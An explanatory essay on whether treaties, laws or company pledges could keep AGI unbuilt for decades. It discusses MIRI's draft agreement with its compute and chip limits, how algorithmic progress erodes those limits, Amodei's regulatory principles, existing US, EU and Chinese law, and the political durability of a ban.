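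Making a refusal more reassuring to rivals also reduces the lab's influence over them. A lab that has paused but could restart within weeks can threaten to resume unless its rivals hold back too. Such threats can sustain cooperation even in a prisoner's dilemma, if the players deal with each other repeatedly. A lab that has refused for good and dismantled its training operation can't make that threat, so its rivals gain nothing from it by holding back. They do have one less competitor to fear, which matters most to a rival that was racing mainly against that lab and very little to one with four others still to beat.

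## Could law or treaty keep AGI unbuilt for decades?

If a rule bound every developer, no rival could lawfully take over the work one lab had abandoned, and labs wouldn't need a private agreement that might break competition law. But the rule would have to cover more than one country. If the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped and nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, developers in another country would probably catch up within a couple of years.

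Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) give these estimates in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which contains a full draft treaty. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded and Soares leads.

### The draft agreement

The draft bans superintelligence, which it defines as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test for that, so Scher and colleagues would presume that anyone who exceeds the training limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. An inspector would have to count operations but wouldn't have to decide whether a model is AGI, the question the imaginary coding company couldn't answer. They also want the limits to take effect before anyone builds an AGI that could automate AI research, so the agreement would keep at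 least that kind of AGI unbuilt.

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than 10²⁴ operations | Prohibited |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ operations | Prohibited |
| Any permitted training run above 10²² operations | Needs approval, monitoring and methods from an approved list |
| Smaller training runs | No approval needed |
| Owning a cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips, or with more memory | Only under monitoring |
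| Running existing models | Allowed |

The H100 is an Nvidia chip, introduced in 2022, that many labs have used to train their models. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so retraining it from scratch would be illegal, though people could keep using it.

The limits on chips and on training support each other. The largest unmonitored cluster, sixteen H100s, can perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second at full speed. If training achieves 40% of that speed, which is fairly typical, the cluster would need 18 days to reach 10²² operations and five years to reach 10²⁴.

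Governments would first have to find the chips. Police and intelligence agencies would trace them through sales records, electricity use, inspections and whistleblowers. Asking owners to declare their chips wouldn't be enough, because the United States and China would each assume the other was hiding some. New chips are easier to track, since very few factories can make them. Once the chips were in monitored data centres, inspectors would check whether they were running existing models or training new ones.

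The United States and China would form an Executive Council, which other countries could join later. The council would oversee a technical body and approve inspections of suspicious sites. Every positive decision by the council would need consensus, and each member could veto the technical body's decisions.

If a country broke the rules, the others would begin with diplomacy and sanctions. They could then disrupt the work by "other means at their disposal," which presumably include sabotage and military force. They would also act against countries that had never joined, since a superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone.

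A country that left would become an outsider, and the agreement denies outsiders the chips and factories they could use to build superintelligence unsupervised. That is a heavier penalty than North Korea faced under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty when it announced its withdrawal in 2003. But it would be weakest against the two most important members, China and the United States, because China has its own chip factories and American companies design most of the best chips. Either country could also start a large training run soon after leaving, since its data centres would still be there. Scher and colleagues considered having everyone dismantle the chips and factories, which might delay such a run by a decade or more. They decided against it so that people could keep using the AI they already had.

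The ban has no end date. Conditions for lifting it might include a record of solving alignment problems over several years, expert consensus that the methods work, and a single AI project under worldwide monitoring. World leaders could add others, such as a plan for dealing with mass unemployment. Scher and colleagues leave the details open, but under the council's voting rule, either the United States or China could keep the ban in place alone.

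They believe the design would have been technically sufficient if governments had adopted it when it was published in November 2025, but they concede that governments had no political will to do so.

### Why a compute limit wears out

The consensus rule lets either country veto a reduction in the limits as well as an increase. A fixed compute limit becomes looser every year as researchers find ways to get the same capability from fewer operations.

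Let L be the limit and g the factor by which the compute needed for a given capability falls each year. After t years, a permitted run achieves as much as a run of L × gᵗ operations would have achieved at the start. If AGI would take D operations using today's methods, it becomes possible within the limit after

t = ln(D/L) / ln(g)

Nobody knows D. The last column of this table assumes that it is 10²⁷, a thousand times the limit.

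| Yearly fall in compute needed (g) | Effect of a permitted run after 5 years | After 10 years | Time until AGI fits within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 7.6 times greater | 58 times greater | 17 years |
| 3 times | 243 times greater | 59,000 times greater | 6.3 years |
| 10 times | 100,000 times greater | 10 billion times greater | 3 years |
| 60 times | 780 million times greater | 6 × 10¹⁷ times greater | 1.7 years |

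Estimates of g cover most of this range. Ho and colleagues' estimate that the compute needed halves about every eight months implies a g of about 2.8, with a range from 1.8 to 5.3. In a more recent survey of the problem, Peter Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates from 3 to 60. (He is a co-author of the draft agreement, and not the Matthew Barnett who argued against an indefinite pause.)

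The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Some measure how much pretraining compute a model needs to predict text as well as an earlier model. Others measure how cheaply a later developer can match an earlier model's test results, which also depends on better data and on training after pretraining. Estimates of the second kind tend to be higher because the later developer can learn from a stronger model's answers.

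A ban would probably slow this progress, because nobody would be building stronger models to learn from, and the benefits of some new methods only appear in runs larger than the limit allows. So the bottom rows of the table are not forecasts for a world with a ban. But even at threefold a year, a fixed limit would be close to useless after a decade. To hold capability constant for ten years, governments would have to cut the limit from 10²⁴ operations to about 1.7 × 10¹⁹. A gaming graphics card that performs 10¹⁴ operations a second could complete a run of that size in about five days, again at 40% of full speed. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers, and think it would be wrong to try.

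The small unmonitored clusters would become a problem sooner. If training became three times as efficient each year, then after four years 16 H100s could take about three weeks to train a model that would originally have needed 10²⁴ FLOP, the original limit.

### Restricting research

Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict research into better methods as well as chip use. The table shows that if the restrictions cut g from 3 to 1.5, the effect of a permitted run would grow about a thousand times less over ten years.

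Besides steady improvement, they worry that a single invention can bring several years' progress at once, with little warning. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to roughly two years of progress. Someone might also find a way to build AI with far less compute than current methods need, and the limits on training might then never apply.

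The agreement would ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes violations harder to detect, but exempt work on specific applications such as self-driving cars. That line is hard to draw, because engineers who find a better way to train a car's vision system can use it on a language model too. A graduate student who invented such a method couldn't try it in a run above 10²² operations until the technical body added it to the approved list. Narrow scientific models can also exceed that limit. EvolutionaryScale's protein model ESM3 took about 10²⁴ operations to train in 2024, so its successor might need an exemption.

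Scher and colleagues acknowledge that restricting research is "normally a bad idea". In the United States, such restrictions would also face a constitutional challenge. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code. The government can restrict speech for a strong enough reason, and already restricts some publication of nuclear research, but a ban on publishing the mathematics of training AI would be unusually broad.

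To enforce the restrictions, governments would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence. If inspectors found an unfamiliar method in a training run, that would be evidence of forbidden research. Only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute, so a government that recruited many of the best for a secret programme would probably attract attention. But researchers could move to a country that refuses interviews, and states may not let inspectors into classified laboratories even when they have nothing to hide. Early experiments also need little compute, and nobody would be monitoring small experiments.

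The most serious gap may be that the draft lets people keep running existing models. Interviewing researchers does little good if AI systems can do the research. Treating existing models as safe to run was a reasonable simplification when Scher and colleagues wrote their draft. By September 2026, however, OpenAI claimed to have an automated research intern that worked under human direction. A treaty signed in 2027 would probably have to control what such models do as well as who trains new ones.

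### Developments that could close the window

In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett lists 15 changes that would leave governments unable to restrain AI even if they wanted to, and judges how hard each would be to reverse.

| Reversible | Difficult to reverse | Almost impossible to reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Ways to cheat the monitoring of chips | Losing track of existing chips | Continued progress in algorithms |
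| Political influence of AI companies | Losing track of new chip production | New methods, or gains from running models for longer |
| States refusing international inspection | Training spread across many small clusters | Development of a catastrophically dangerous model |
| Weak deterrence and enforcement | Failure of research restrictions | Release of such a model |
| | Society's dependence on AI, and loss of public support for limits | Release of models that act autonomously |
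| | Geopolitical changes | |

The evidence is strongest on hardware. A few large data centres still hold most of the world's AI computing power, and a handful of companies make the chips and the machines used to produce them. Governments could therefore begin tracking chips now. But smuggled chips leave few records, and some states might stockpile chips at military sites if they expected a ban. A growing number of hidden chips could be dangerous even as a tiny share of the total, because a secret training run needs a certain amount of compute, however much others have.

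He also uses hardware and storage figures to argue for stopping before a dangerous model exists. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. The weights of the largest open models, which anyone can download, take up about one terabyte and fit on a cheap portable drive. A lab that deleted a dangerous model might therefore be unable to prove to another country that no copy remained.

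Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, so a cluster small enough to escape monitoring under the draft agreement could hold a one-terabyte model. If a dangerous model of that size leaked after the agreement took effect, inspectors would have to monitor thousands of small clusters as well as large data centres.

Whether that has already happened depends on what counts as dangerous. Peter Barnett includes models that could substantially help to develop a catastrophic successor, or that someone could modify to do so. By that definition, the strongest models of late 2026 are at least close to dangerous, since OpenAI has judged that Astra can attack well-protected computer systems, and labs use their models to build the next ones. The easiest kind of ban, which involves monitoring training but not use, may therefore already be out of date. Restraint may still be possible, because the most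 dangerous models remain inside a few companies and an attacker who stole one would still need to improve it.

The judgements about reversibility are his own, and other researchers might rank the dangers differently. It is easy to accept that publishing an algorithm is "almost impossible" to reverse, since people can't unlearn it. But he may be optimistic in calling a state's refusal of inspections "reversible", because governments have sometimes refused each other's inspectors for decades. He recommends acting early because people may not recognise the point of no return when it comes. A sceptic could reply that this argument supports acting early against almost any technology. But the first step, a register of large chip clusters, is cheap, and a government that wanted only to slow AI down would need one too.

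### Slowing down without stopping

Amodei's plan for legislation would allow companies to build AGI by default, and would regulate only frontier companies. Anthropic (2026) proposed in June to define these as developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations that also earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. Anthropic would begin mandatory testing at ten times the model size at which MIRI's researchers would ban training.

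In November Amodei set out five principles:

1. Companies assess the risks each time they start training a frontier model or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders test the models. The government can block a release, an internal use or a training run that poses an unacceptable risk.
3. Independent evaluators work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
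4. After a company develops a much more capable frontier model, it waits 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the capabilities of future ones.
5. The government blocks models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) adds that federal law would set a minimum, which states could exceed in many areas, and that companies would remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness, even if they had followed the rules. According to Diario TI, Amodei wants a qualified agency to choose the capability thresholds and does not propose specific ones himself.

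The 60-to-90-day wait is the most novel of the five. In *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Eli Lifland (2026) estimated its effect using a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If the wait began in January 2027 and applied to every small improvement, the median estimates are that it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI able to do nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. The ranges around these medians are very wide. For Anthropic's six-week postponement of pretraining, the model gives a median delay of only two or three days, an estimate Lifland thinks is slightly too low. So a wait that recurs with every model may matter more than a longer one-time pause.

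The responsible agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Even a thirty-year wait would stop only the fastest form of recursive self-improvement. It wouldn't ban AGI, because companies could still build it more slowly using human researchers and older models.

The power to block training is a better starting point for a ban. Under Amodei's second and fifth principles, officials have to find a danger and act on it. A legislature could instead require companies to prove safety, by making every large training run illegal until officials approved it and setting a safety standard that no company could yet meet. This burden of proof is the main difference between Amodei's present plan and a conditional prohibition, and a single sentence of legislation could shift it. In June Amodei himself wrote that stricter rules might become necessary if AI came to resemble "weaponizable nuclear materials"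 more than aeroplanes.

But capability thresholds are harder to enforce in advance than compute limits. Engineers know how many operations a training run will take before it starts, but they can usually measure capabilities only once there is a model to test. If a model turns out to be too dangerous to exist, somebody will already have its weights. A ban based on capability would therefore need repeated tests during training and a threshold well below the danger level.

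OpenAI's proposal partly avoids this by using perplexity (how well a model predicts text), because a lab could stop a training run as soon as it reached the limit. A perplexity limit also stays equally strict as training methods improve, unlike a compute limit. If researchers discover a method that needs a third of the compute, they can reach the perplexity limit with less compute, but their models still can't predict text any better than the limit allows.

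A perplexity limit has other problems. The measurement depends on the text a lab uses, so every lab would need the same secret test. Later training can also make a model more useful while making its predictions no better, or even worse. Outsiders also can't measure perplexity from satellite images or electricity bills, which can reveal a large data centre. A lasting ban would probably need both a compute limit, to reveal who is training something large, and a perplexity limit, to restrict what they can make with that compute.

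OpenAI doesn't intend its limits to keep AGI unbuilt, since they would rise over time. To do that, governments would have to set the limit below human level and raise it only after the kind of proof that Scher and colleagues require.

| Proposal | What would turn it into a lasting ban | What could still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessments and evaluators inside companies | Nothing by themselves, though a ban could use the same inspectors | Anything the government doesn't block |
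| Government power to block models | Making approval compulsory before each large run | Runs too small to need approval |
| 60-to-90-day wait | No length would be enough | AGI built by people with older models |
| Capability thresholds | A fixed threshold below AGI, with tests during training | Abilities that the tests miss |
| Perplexity limits | A fixed limit below human level | Gains from tools and later training; hidden runs |
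| Compute limit | It already is one, if governments keep lowering it | Better algorithms, unless governments restrict research |

Both companies' plans also lack a way to deal with China. Lifland thinks reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years, far longer than the American lead, and so would require an international deal. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time and show China that the United States was serious, and would resume slowly only if negotiations failed. Amodei also wants coordination with China, but his five principles are for American law.

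### What the law requires today

No law in the United States, the European Union or China forbids labs from building AGI. Existing rules mostly concern what companies must disclose and what they may sell.

Congress has set no limit on AI training. President Trump signed an executive order on AI in 2026, but Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei wanted it to require testing for the gravest risks, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed in September, is voluntary. A lawsuit against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX seeks to stop AI development altogether, according to the Bulgarian news site Actualno. To win, the plaintiffs would have to persuade a court that building AI breaches an existing legal duty.

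California, New York and Illinois have passed transparency laws with Anthropic's support. California's law, SB 53, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million if a developer breaks its own framework, so a lab that wrote a refusal to build AGI into its framework could be held to it. But the lab could change the framework as long as it published the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The penalty is also small for a large lab, since Anthropic's computing contracts cost about $1 million every twelve minutes. Companies can also keep the legal document separate from their real commitments. Anthropic, as thezvi points out, wrote one framework to comply with SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy alongside it.

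The European Union's AI Act of 2024 goes further. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and its developer must then assess and reduce the risks. The European Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is more, and can order it to restrict or withdraw a model. But the Act applies to the European market, so a company that trained AGI in Texas and used it only for its own research there would largely escape it.

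China's main rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, cover services offered to the public. Companies whose services could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. The rules exempt organisations that develop AI without offering it to the public in China, so a laboratory could train an AGI without being subject to them.

After Trump and Xi Jinping met in September 2026, the United States announced a hotline for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue between the two countries, with another exchange due by November. A hotline could stop an accident from turning into a crisis, and negotiators would need a channel like it before they could discuss inspections, but it doesn't limit what either country builds. Alberto reports that in September Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". China's state-run *Global Times* described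 Amodei's call for a slowdown as an attempt to preserve American dominance.

Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, which may improve the chances of legislation. Trump could veto it, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in each house.

### Outlasting a change of government

A ban adopted in 2027 and meant to last thirty years would have to survive eight American presidential elections and probably a change of leader in China, since Xi Jinping is 73. Treaties are easier for the United States to leave than to join. Ratifying one requires the approval of two thirds of the Senate, but presidents have withdrawn from treaties without asking Congress, as George W. Bush did when he left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002.

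Suppose there is a 10% chance after each election that the new administration wants to leave the treaty. If the president can decide alone, the ban has a 43% chance of lasting through eight elections. If Congress must agree, and does so half the time, the chance rises to 66%. Congress can require its approval, as it did in December 2023 with a law that bars a president from leaving NATO without it. It could also put the limits on training into an ordinary statute, which would stay in force until Congress repealed it, even if the treaty collapsed.

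Most laws against a technology can stay unchanged, but a compute limit weakens as algorithms improve unless legislators keep lowering it. The law could lower the limit automatically, perhaps by a factor of three each year, unless a technical body showed that algorithms were improving more slowly. Opponents would then have to win a vote to stop the reductions. The schedule couldn't continue indefinitely, since in five years it would bring the limit down to about 4 × 10²¹, which many ordinary scientific models exceed, but it would give governments a few years to find a better measure.

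Reviews of the ban itself should be much rarer than reviews of the limit. If the law expires every five years, a majority has to vote to renew it each time, possibly just as a company announces that it could cure cancer if parliament let it continue. A fixed review can still be useful if the ban stays in force when the review ends without agreement.

A lasting ban would also need people who gain from keeping it. Scher and colleagues' design would unintentionally create some powerful beneficiaries, because companies with strong existing models could keep selling them while no newcomer could lawfully train a better one. OpenAI and Anthropic might lose most of their value when governments announced the ban, but ten years later they could be its best-funded defenders. Workers whose jobs AGI would have replaced are a larger group, though many would never know they had benefited. Chipmakers and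 AI researchers would mostly lose and would keep lobbying for exemptions.

Polls suggest that the American public would accept strict rules. When Gallup surveyed about 3,100 adults in the spring of 2025, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Only 9% preferred faster development with fewer rules. In June 2025, the Pew Research Center found that 50% of adults were more concerned than excited about AI's growing role in daily life, up from 37% in 2021.

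None of the survey respondents had been asked to give anything up. It is easier to accept slower progress in a survey than after a rival country announces a breakthrough, and few voters choose a president because of AI. Peter Barnett expects restraint to become harder once people depend on more powerful systems. That is a reason to act before then, since a ban that lets people keep the AI they already use takes away nothing visible.

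Public support may matter more for passing a ban than for keeping it. When Germany closed its last three nuclear reactors in April 2023, a poll for the broadcaster ARD found that 59% of Germans thought the phase-out was wrong. The closures went ahead anyway because keeping the reactors open would have required a new law, and the Greens, who had campaigned against nuclear power for decades, were in the government.
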